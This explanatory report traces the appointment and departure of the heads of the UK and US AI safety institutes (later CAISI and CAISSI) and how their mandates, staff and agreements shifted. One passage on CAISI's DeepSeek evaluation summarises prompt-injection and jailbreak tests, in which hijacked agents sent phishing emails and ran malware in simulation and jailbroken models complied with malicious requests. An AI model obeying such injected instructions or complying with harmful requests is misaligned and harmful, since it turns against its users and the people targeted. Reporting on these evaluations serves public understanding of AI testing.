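# How the heads of AI safety institutes are appointed, and what their departure changes

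## How the first heads were chosen, 2023 to 2024

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023. Both are small, sit inside a larger department, and rely on AI companies to volunteer their models for testing. Each has since changed its name and its head. Because neither has a statutory basis, much of what it does can change with the person in charge, so how a government picks that person matters more than it would at an older agency.

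Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), described three kinds of work in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at a Washington think tank. The institute was building sets of tests to run on new models before their release. It wrote guidance for developers, such as a July 2024 draft on preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. It also researched open questions, such as why models produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work best. Kelly called the institute "not a regulatory organization", and developers could ignore its guidance without breaking any rule.

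The British institute had much the same purpose. The UK government explained in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that ministers wanted the state to have its own technical expertise and expected a better understanding of the risks to inform later regulation. After almost eight months of work, including its time as a taskforce, the institute reported that it had begun testing models before release.

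### Two offices without a statute

The American institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed at the end of October 2023. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, to evaluate what AI systems can do and to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Commerce set up the institute inside NIST "at the direction of President Biden", according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

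A decision within the executive branch kept the institute in existence, and a later administration could revise that decision without asking Congress. AP's *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute* says the order itself established the institute, but the link was looser, since the institute survived when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

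The institute's funding was also insecure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called it an "unfunded mandate" in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. In January 2024, a bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million for the institute. By the end of that year, trade groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Making a body permanent in this way is usually called codification. Congress writes the body's existence and duties into a statute, so that an executive decision alone cannot end it.

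Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government committed an initial £100 million in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) throughout. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), the department's most senior civil servant was accountable for the taskforce's spending, and ministers were accountable to Parliament for the taskforce. No Act of Parliament gave the institute duties of its own.

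The head of one of these institutes has few of the lasting legal powers that the head of a regulator can rely on. He or she must keep companies willing to cooperate, persuade scientists to work for government pay, defend the budget and interpret a mandate that ministers can rewrite. A minister can change the institute without amending any law, and choosing a different head may be enough.

### Four routes to the post

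Governments fill a post of this kind in four main ways, though the categories overlap.

| Route | Who chooses | Who can remove | When the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | An elected leader, or a deputy such as a department's secretary; no competition needed | The same official or a successor, at will | The appointee normally leaves |
| Career official | The department, on merit | The department, for cause or poor performance | The official stays, but may have to change posts |
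| Open competition | The department, after advertising the post and ranking the applicants | Depends on the kind of contract the winner holds | Depends on the contract |
| Acting or interim head | The department's leaders | The same leaders, by naming someone else | New leaders can keep or replace the acting head at once |

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *United States Government Policy and Supporting Positions* (2024), commonly called the Plum Book, sets out the American rules. It lists more than 7,000 leadership and support posts that may be open to appointment without competition. Top managers in most agencies belong to the Senior Executive Service (SES), which has both career members and "noncareer" members, who are political appointees. By law, noncareer members may fill no more than 10 percent of SES posts across the government. An agency head has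 only to certify that a noncareer appointee is qualified, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, must approve each use of the appointment authority. The appointing official can dismiss noncareer executives for loss of confidence or a change in policy, and they cannot appeal. Similar rules cover Schedule C, a category for lower-ranking aides in confidential or policy-making jobs.

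A career executive has to win an advertised competition, so in the American case the second and third routes largely coincide. After a year's probation, the agency can remove that person from the SES only for cause or poor performance. This protects the person's employment but not their particular post. A new agency head may not reassign a career executive involuntarily for the first 120 days, but can then do so within the agency and the same commuting area on 15 days' written notice. A new Commerce Secretary who disliked a career head of the institute could therefore move that person to another post at the same level after four months. The protection has since weakened, because in February 2026 OPM issued a final rule that makes it easier for agencies to dismiss some employees. OPM reasoned that agencies need a practical way to remove people who bring partisanship into their official duties.

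Two other arrangements make the distinction between political and career posts less clear. An agency can make a limited term appointment of up to three years, for example to head a special project, and whoever made the appointment can end it at will. Political appointees can also convert to permanent posts if they follow the hiring rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Political-to-Career Conversions (“Burrowing In”)* (2024) notes that these conversions are frequent around a change of administration.

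Acting heads have the weakest position. The federal law that limits how long an acting official may fill a vacant post covers only posts that need Senate confirmation. The institute's directorship does not need it, so no legal deadline forces a department to name a permanent head.

### What continuity means

A change of head may affect an institute a great deal or very little. "Continuity" is too vague a term for judging how much, so it helps to divide it into four parts.

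The mandate is the body's tasks and the risks it looks for. Staff means how many people remain, and especially whether the senior scientists do. Agreements with developers are those under which companies hand over models for testing, and they continue only if the companies keep doing so. Published work means the guidance and test results already issued, which a new head can keep, revise or withdraw, and whether the body keeps publishing.

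These parts can change separately. An institute could lose its director but keep every agreement, or be told to study something else with the same staff. Under Kelly, the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and it had also published the draft guidance on misuse. The agreements and the guidance are the things to look for after each later change of head.

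### Kelly and her team

On 7 February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly director. Kelly was then a special assistant to the President at the National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy, and had helped write the AI order. Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), also lists work in the Obama White House, on the Biden transition team and at a financial technology start-up. Lael Brainard, who ran the council, welcomed the choice because Kelly would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI", which is a more usual thing to say of a political appointee than of a neutral official.

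Raimondo named Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, to serve alongside Kelly. Tabassi was a senior research scientist at NIST and had led work on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Chowdhury found the NIST setting reassuring because, she told VentureBeat, its people are federal employees rather than appointees, so their work does not change to suit whoever is in power. That description fits Tabassi reasonably well but Kelly poorly.

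It is less clear whether Kelly was legally a political appointee, because neither the announcement nor the biography gives her hiring category. The Plum Book lists posts as of 16 July 2024, when she had been director for five months. Its Commerce chapter includes NIST's Senate-confirmed director and ten political appointees at NIST in communications, legislative and external affairs, but neither Kelly nor the institute. That counts against a noncareer SES or Schedule C appointment, since the book should include both. However, the book excludes SES posts reserved for career officials, and it may also have omissions. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, has since urged OPM to ensure that reportable posts appear in the book's online successor.

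If she had converted to a permanent civil service job, OPM would have had to approve the move. Her name is not in OPM's *Report on Political Appointees to Nonpolitical Permanent Positions* (2025), which covers October 2024 to January 2025, and none of the entries with a withheld name concerns a move into Commerce. This is only slight evidence that she did not convert, because she took the post months before the period began, though the list does include some appointments that agencies had made years earlier without seeking approval. Her formal category is not in any of the public records where one would expect it, and it remains unclear whether a new Secretary could have dismissed her at will. In practice she was chosen the way political appointees are: a cabinet member picked her from the President's staff, and nobody announced a competition.

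Raimondo appointed the rest of the team the same way in April 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she named Paul Christiano head of AI safety, Adam Russell chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, Rob Reich senior advisor, and Mark Latonero head of international engagement. Reich was on leave from a professorship at Stanford. Christiano had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, and had joined the advisory board of the British taskforce in September 2023.

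In March, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said that NIST employees had threatened to resign over it. The employees feared that his ties to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophe. The article also reported that the choice was said to have come directly from Raimondo, and that one source complained of a rushed hiring process. But Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the order's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and argued that the order's deadlines required fast hiring.

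Anonymous threats are weak evidence, and they do not show how many people felt this way. The dispute is still informative about independence, because VentureBeat itself described the post as non-political and neither side's case depended on party affiliation. The reported worry was that Christiano's ties to an intellectual movement would influence the institute's work, and calling the post non-political does not resolve that concern.

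### Hogarth and Ilott

Britain split the leadership of its AI safety body between an outsider and a civil servant, and appointed the outsider first. On 18 June 2023 the government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth had founded the concert company Songkick and a venture capital fund, Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. An investor in the AI industry has a conflict of interest when he leads a body that tests the industry's products. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large general-purpose systems the taskforce was to study) or make safety tools for them.

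Oliver Ilott was director by September. He had previously run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office and, before that, led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID taskforce and worked on Brexit. In the progress report, Hogarth thanked the Prime Minister for "releasing" him, which suggests he was transferred within the civil service. Neither Hogarth's announcement nor Ilott's mentions an open competition.

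Ilott, a career official, reached his post through the office of the head of government, much as Kelly had. But his job, unlike hers, did not depend on that leader staying in office. He was still at the institute well after Rishi Sunak ceased to be Prime Minister, and left only when he was promoted within DSIT in 2025.

The division of labour seems to have helped with recruitment, and the £100 million no doubt did too. Hogarth reported that in June 2023 the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. By February 2024 the institute had 24 researchers, with Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as research director, and aimed to triple their number within the year, according to UKTN (2024).

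### Political and career leaders elsewhere in government

Two institutes are too few for statistical analysis, but there is research on the wider American government. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis used grades that the White House budget office gave to federal programs under President George W. Bush. The grades ran from 0 to 100 and covered each program's purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. Programs under politically appointed bureau chiefs got systematically lower grades than those under chiefs from the civil service. Experience appeared to explain part of the gap, since career chiefs had spent longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in the job, and both were associated with higher grades. Appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the grades.

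Presidents do not assign appointees to programs at random, though, and the programs they give to loyal people may differ from others in ways that no statistical control captures. The people who graded the programs also worked for the President. And the finding about experience hardly applies to a three-month-old institute, because nobody had any experience there. Kelly presented her years at a start-up as preparation for building a "nimble" office within government, and that background may matter more in a new institute than in an established bureau.

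In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis followed federal careers from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose outlook was far from the new president's. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found strong partisan cycles among appointees, but almost none in the civil service as a whole. The two results are compatible if the departures are concentrated among senior officials, a group that includes the heads of institutes.

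Spenkuch, Teso and Xu also found that the same procurement officers oversaw contracts with larger cost overruns under a president of the other party than under one of their own. The difference was about 8 percent of the average overrun. The researchers suggest that lower morale is the likely reason. Procurement is very different from testing AI models, but the effect on motivation may well carry over, and a career head who stays on after an election may not bring the same commitment to the new government's priorities.

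Democratic accountability is one serious argument for political heads. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *Tales From the Swamp* that voters can punish a president for a bad cabinet secretary but have no recourse against a career official, who stays whoever wins. By its count, career employees make up over 99.8 percent of the federal workforce. For an AI safety institute, the argument is strongest for the mandate, because which risks deserve public money is a political choice that elected leaders should be able to change. It is much weaker for the tests, since an election cannot settle whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Responsiveness also does not strictly require a political head, because ministers can give a career official new instructions.

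The other advantage is access. Kelly's institute depended on expertise in the defence and intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and the Energy Department, none of which answered to her, and a director whom the White House already trusted had a better chance of getting their help. But this kind of access is tied to one administration. Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of the change of president. Ilott's good connections from Downing Street were also tied to a particular Prime Minister, though he still had a civil service career after the election.

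## Kelly's departure and the renaming of the US institute, 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, The Hill reported. The institute kept its staff and its place inside NIST, but the order had given it most of its work. The new administration took another four and a half months to announce what it wanted the institute to do. In that time the institute lost its director and nearly lost many of its staff.

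### Kelly's exit

Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she would leave on Wednesday 5 February, a year after Raimondo had named her. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) quoted her as calling the institute's mission "vital to the future of AI innovation". The press coverage gives no reason for her departure and does not report a dismissal. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, pointed to her strong ties to the Biden administration, and people who enter government with a president often leave with him. She may equally have had a better offer. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, would normally have decided her future, but the Senate did not confirm him until about two weeks after she left.

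She went to Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models the institute had agreed to test. The Daily Beast dates the move to March. In a Fortune article that December, Kelly (2025) gave her title as Head of Beneficial Deployments. No report suggests that the prospect of a job affected the institute's tests. Still, when a director moves within two months to a company her office tests, outsiders have more reason to doubt the office's independence.

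NIST had no permanent director either. Laurie Locascio had left in January to run the American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit that administers industry standards, and Craig Burkhardt was acting director. By law he could serve in that role for only 210 days, until about August, according to Axios (2025), whereas Kelly's old post had no such deadline.

### Paris and the job cuts

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the third of the AI summits that Britain had begun in 2023. The American institute's technical staff had planned to go, but the administration cancelled their trips, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Vice President JD Vance went with officials including two from the White House science office. The administration also dropped the other officials from Commerce and Homeland Security who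 were due to attend, so the cancellations do not show that anyone singled out the institute. Some of the press nevertheless took them as a sign that the institute was out of favour.

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and described the institute as "gutted". The 497 were about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted employees on probation, whom agencies can dismiss much more easily. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new, so far more of them were at risk than in an older office.

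The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the CHIPS programme of subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, so at most 31 worked elsewhere in NIST. Nobody published a separate figure for the institute, which may have lost a few administrators or nobody at all. The count also leaves out anyone who resigned in February expecting to be dismissed. Apart from any such resignations, the institute's scientists kept their jobs through the month when several newspapers and advocacy groups had expected them to go.

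### A new name and a new list of duties

In May the administration was planning to rename the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work, according to a source cited in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. On 3 June Lutnick announced a different name, without the word "safety": the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office remained within NIST.

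In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passing as national security, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, which had no power to limit anyone. He also promised in the same passage that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards", and Carvao (2025) called the combination "somewhat contradictory". The department's list of duties is more informative than his rhetoric.

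| Duty | US AISI, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Tests before release, for risks to national security and public safety | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary, with developers | Voluntary, with developers and outside evaluators |
| Guidance | Voluntary, including a draft on preventing misuse | Voluntary, with an emphasis on security |
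| Other agencies | Chaired a joint testing taskforce | Develops and runs tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| AI-generated content | Work on watermarking | Not on the list |
| Foreign models | Not among the main tasks Kelly described | Assesses adversaries' models, who is adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with allied institutes | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

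Testing, voluntary agreements and work with other agencies stayed on the list of duties. Watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, was dropped, though Kelly had made it a focus in early 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The two foreign duties were the main additions. CAISI was also to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

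The institute's focus on national security began before it was renamed. In November 2024 Raimondo's department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute chaired. Its remit covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Lutnick inherited this security work and made it more prominent by leaving out some of the subjects that had accompanied it.

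Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson had opposed the job cuts in February and had an interest in presenting the institute's survival as settled policy. A writer for Tech Policy Press saw a break, at least in foreign relations, and wrote that CAISI "does not seem interested in collaboration, but in capture". The writer thought the new duties called into question the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of similar bodies that had first met in San Francisco in November 2024, but conceded that the old institute had also been a place for the United States to assert its dominance.

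Carson's reading has held up better for the testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recalled that people had expected the office to turn from safety to accelerating AI, yet it had kept evaluating models. The international network has also survived, though it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and NIST lists its publications alongside CAISI's. But lobbying against other countries' AI laws is hard to describe as part of the old institute's core mission. An office that does this while measuring risks may find it awkward to publish a result that strengthens the case for regulation.

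In July 2025, the administration gave CAISI a second set of instructions in America's AI Action Plan, its general strategy for AI. The plan directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. It also directed CAISI to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including hackers, as described in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

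### Who stayed, and who was in charge

At least two of the seven leaders Raimondo had named in 2024 left: Kelly, and Rob Reich, the senior advisor on leave from Stanford. In a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich said he had held the appointment "over the course of the past year". A professor's leave usually ends after a year or two, so his return is weak evidence of a political purge.

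Paul Christiano's appointment had been the most disputed of the seven, but he outlasted the director he had worked for and remained through a change of government. He was still head of AI safety in July 2026. At about that time, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as small but widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. CAISI was also recruiting, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to help carry out the Action Plan as federal employees or guest researchers.

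It is unclear who ran the office for the 14 months between Kelly's exit and April 2026, when the administration chose a new director. A week after the renaming, Burkhardt briefed NIST's outside advisory committee on leadership changes (*NIST Announcements*, 2025). He listed seven officials, including an acting chief counsel and an acting head of facilities, and told the committee about CAISI, but named nobody as its head. Somebody must have approved its work day to day, possibly an acting director who attracted no publicity.

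Lutnick rewrote the mandate when the office had no publicly known director. He could have done the same if Kelly had stayed, because no statute protected the office's duties. The change of government therefore explains the new mandate better than her departure does. The technical work seems to have depended more on Christiano and his colleagues than on whoever held the top post.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

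The institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Neither company let its agreement lapse when Kelly left or when Lutnick changed the mandate, though either could have. In September 2025 NIST reported that CAISI had recently worked with both companies and the British institute to find security weaknesses in the companies' systems, and that the companies had made improvements as a result. NIST added that CAISI had been helping American developers "for the last year", a period that began when Kelly still led the institute under its old name.

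CAISI did, however, renegotiate its two original partnership agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In May 2026, when CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a spokesperson told Axios that the original partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding, which are written agreements that usually have no legal force). NIST did not date the renegotiation or describe the new terms, so it is impossible to tell whether CAISI gained or lost access.

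Other details in the same announcement suggest close cooperation. Developers frequently gave CAISI models with some or all of the safeguards removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, although the June 2025 mandate had mentioned only unclassified evaluations. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many dated from Kelly's time.

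The TRAINS taskforce grew over the same period. It had started with Commerce, the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, and evaluators from across the government used it to comment on CAISI's tests. Raimondo's department had expected the taskforce to expand, so the new administration was carrying out its predecessor's plan. Agencies had not drifted away after Kelly left, though the number of members does not measure how much each one contributes.

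### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known publication of 2025 was its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released on 30 September. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

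In the security tests, the testers tried to hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When the testers used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

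NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, but it compared only DeepSeek's best model with a single American one, which cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. That does not show that American models are cheaper in general. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This is a legitimate thing to study, though it differs from the "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick had listed in June.

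Lutnick said in the release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The second claim is a policy conclusion, which benchmarks cannot establish. His comments do not make the measurements wrong, and other researchers can rerun the public benchmarks. The choice of subject was still political, since the President had ordered the office to publish evaluations of Chinese models specifically. When CAISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that same month, NIST issued a short notice and referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the details. Voluntary testing may require such discretion, because a company that expects public embarrassment can stop sharing its models. But the discretion also meant that the public learned much more from CAISI about the flaws of a Chinese competitor than about those of the American companies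 it worked with.

CAISI kept publishing after Kelly left and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported a halt to CAISI's research publications, but the halt came in 2026, after the administration had begun to name new directors.

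## Three American heads in four months, and the attempt to write the office into law, 2026

CAISI had no publicly known director for 14 months. The administration then chose two in April 2026, and both had left by the end of July. Over the same months, White House officials began deciding what the office could publish, and a House committee approved a bill that would give it a basis in law.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

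The first choice was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He held the post for about four days. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company and the administration were in a legal battle at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

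In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) gave a milder version, in which the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still in onboarding. The two accounts are compatible on timing, since someone four days into a government job is normally still in onboarding, but they differ on who made the decision. The Post's version is more plausible, because Commerce could hardly have missed Burns's most recent employer, which was on his LinkedIn profile, when it picked him. Someone above the department probably objected.

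Burns would have had a conflict of interest as director, having come straight from Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests. Ian Hogarth had a similar conflict in Britain and dealt with it by agreeing to sell shares. This was a reasonable objection to Burns, but no report attributes it to the White House. The reported objection was that Anthropic was an opponent of the administration, and later directors could infer that they might lose the job for having good relations with a company out of favour.

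By 23 April Commerce had named Chris Fall instead, with no announced competition for the post. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Earlier he had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked in the White House science office.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and that his superior had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In its April statement, the department called Fall "the next Director", with no indication that the appointment was temporary. But if the search had already begun, the department was expecting a vacancy before the public heard of one, which makes a sudden break less likely.

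Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August, citing public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The reporting is strong for Burns but weak for Fall. The Wall Street Journal article that Khanna cited appeared on 9 June, six weeks before Fall resigned, and the Transformer article described Fall as still in charge. Elsewhere in the letter, Khanna wrote only that Fall had resigned.

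Arvind Raman, the superior who had been looking for candidates, was the new director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. The Senate confirmed him as NIST director on 18 May, and he took office on 30 June, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). In July he also became CAISI's acting director, without a separate Senate vote. He still runs NIST, which is a much larger agency.

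Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November ABC News reported that the office still had none, and Commerce appears not to have announced one by early December. The acting arrangement has therefore lasted longer than Fall's tenure.

### The May agreements and the June halt

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came within weeks of Fall's appointment. They covered testing before release, assessment afterward and joint research. Agreements with three large companies usually take longer than that to negotiate, so Fall probably inherited them nearly finished. Later in May, Commerce removed the section of its website that described them, without explanation. No company is reported to have withdrawn, and two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing was continuing as before, so it seems to have kept its access to the companies'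 models.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rather than CAISI, in charge of a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The three agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI already did this kind of testing, and its agreements allowed for classified work. Some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's job to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing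 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

A week later the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who worked in the White House and was not formally in CAISI's chain of command. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government.

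The administration's reason was security. Officials feared that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They had in mind Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The argument is fair for some results, because attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and where its safeguards fail. It is much weaker for other parts of CAISI's work, such as counting how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives, because that information would not help attackers.

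CAISI's later publications do not fit the security case well. In July, NIST's website carried a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by CAISI and the British institute. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Yet Khanna, citing press reports, complained that CAISI had dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models. So CAISI published a result about cyberattacks, the subject that most worried officials, but apparently left out harmless results about propaganda. Perhaps the order had an exception for work with allies or for foreign models, but the administration has not published the order's terms.

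Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the administration in a letter on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, was only copied.

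Khanna's letter focused on China. He argued that CAISI needed a permanent leader while Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind American ones, and he noted that Trump's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese propaganda in models and publish the results where appropriate. He asked Lutnick to justify the removals, the missing web page and the halt by 1 September. In November, ABC News still described the research as unpublished, so neither letter seems to have reversed the order.

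Fall also had little influence on the largest AI decision of his tenure. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down Mythos and a related model, Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Fall holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated on the sidelines of the G7 summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

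### A new name and a line to the White House

In the autumn the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ANSI still used the old name on 4 September, and Reuters used the new one on 12 October. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and the government adopted it elsewhere too. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by 30 September. A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The 2025 renaming came with a new list of duties, but this one apparently did not.

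A change in who directs the staff may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the office six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. In November two former officials told ABC News that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and it is unclear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

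The White House side of this reporting line has since changed too. On 20 November, Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* (2026) reported that Cairncross was leaving. DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) reported that Clayton will run the office until the Senate votes on Davies. If the arrangement still stands, CAISSI's staff now work for an acting director and answer in part to an interim national cyber director, who is also the country's intelligence chief.

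Supporters of the move argue that closeness to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos lends some support to this, since the people who settled it had access to the president. But if Lutnick's invitation dates from April, the White House was already helping to manage the office in June, and its director still had only a marginal role. The reported change has not visibly brought more money either.

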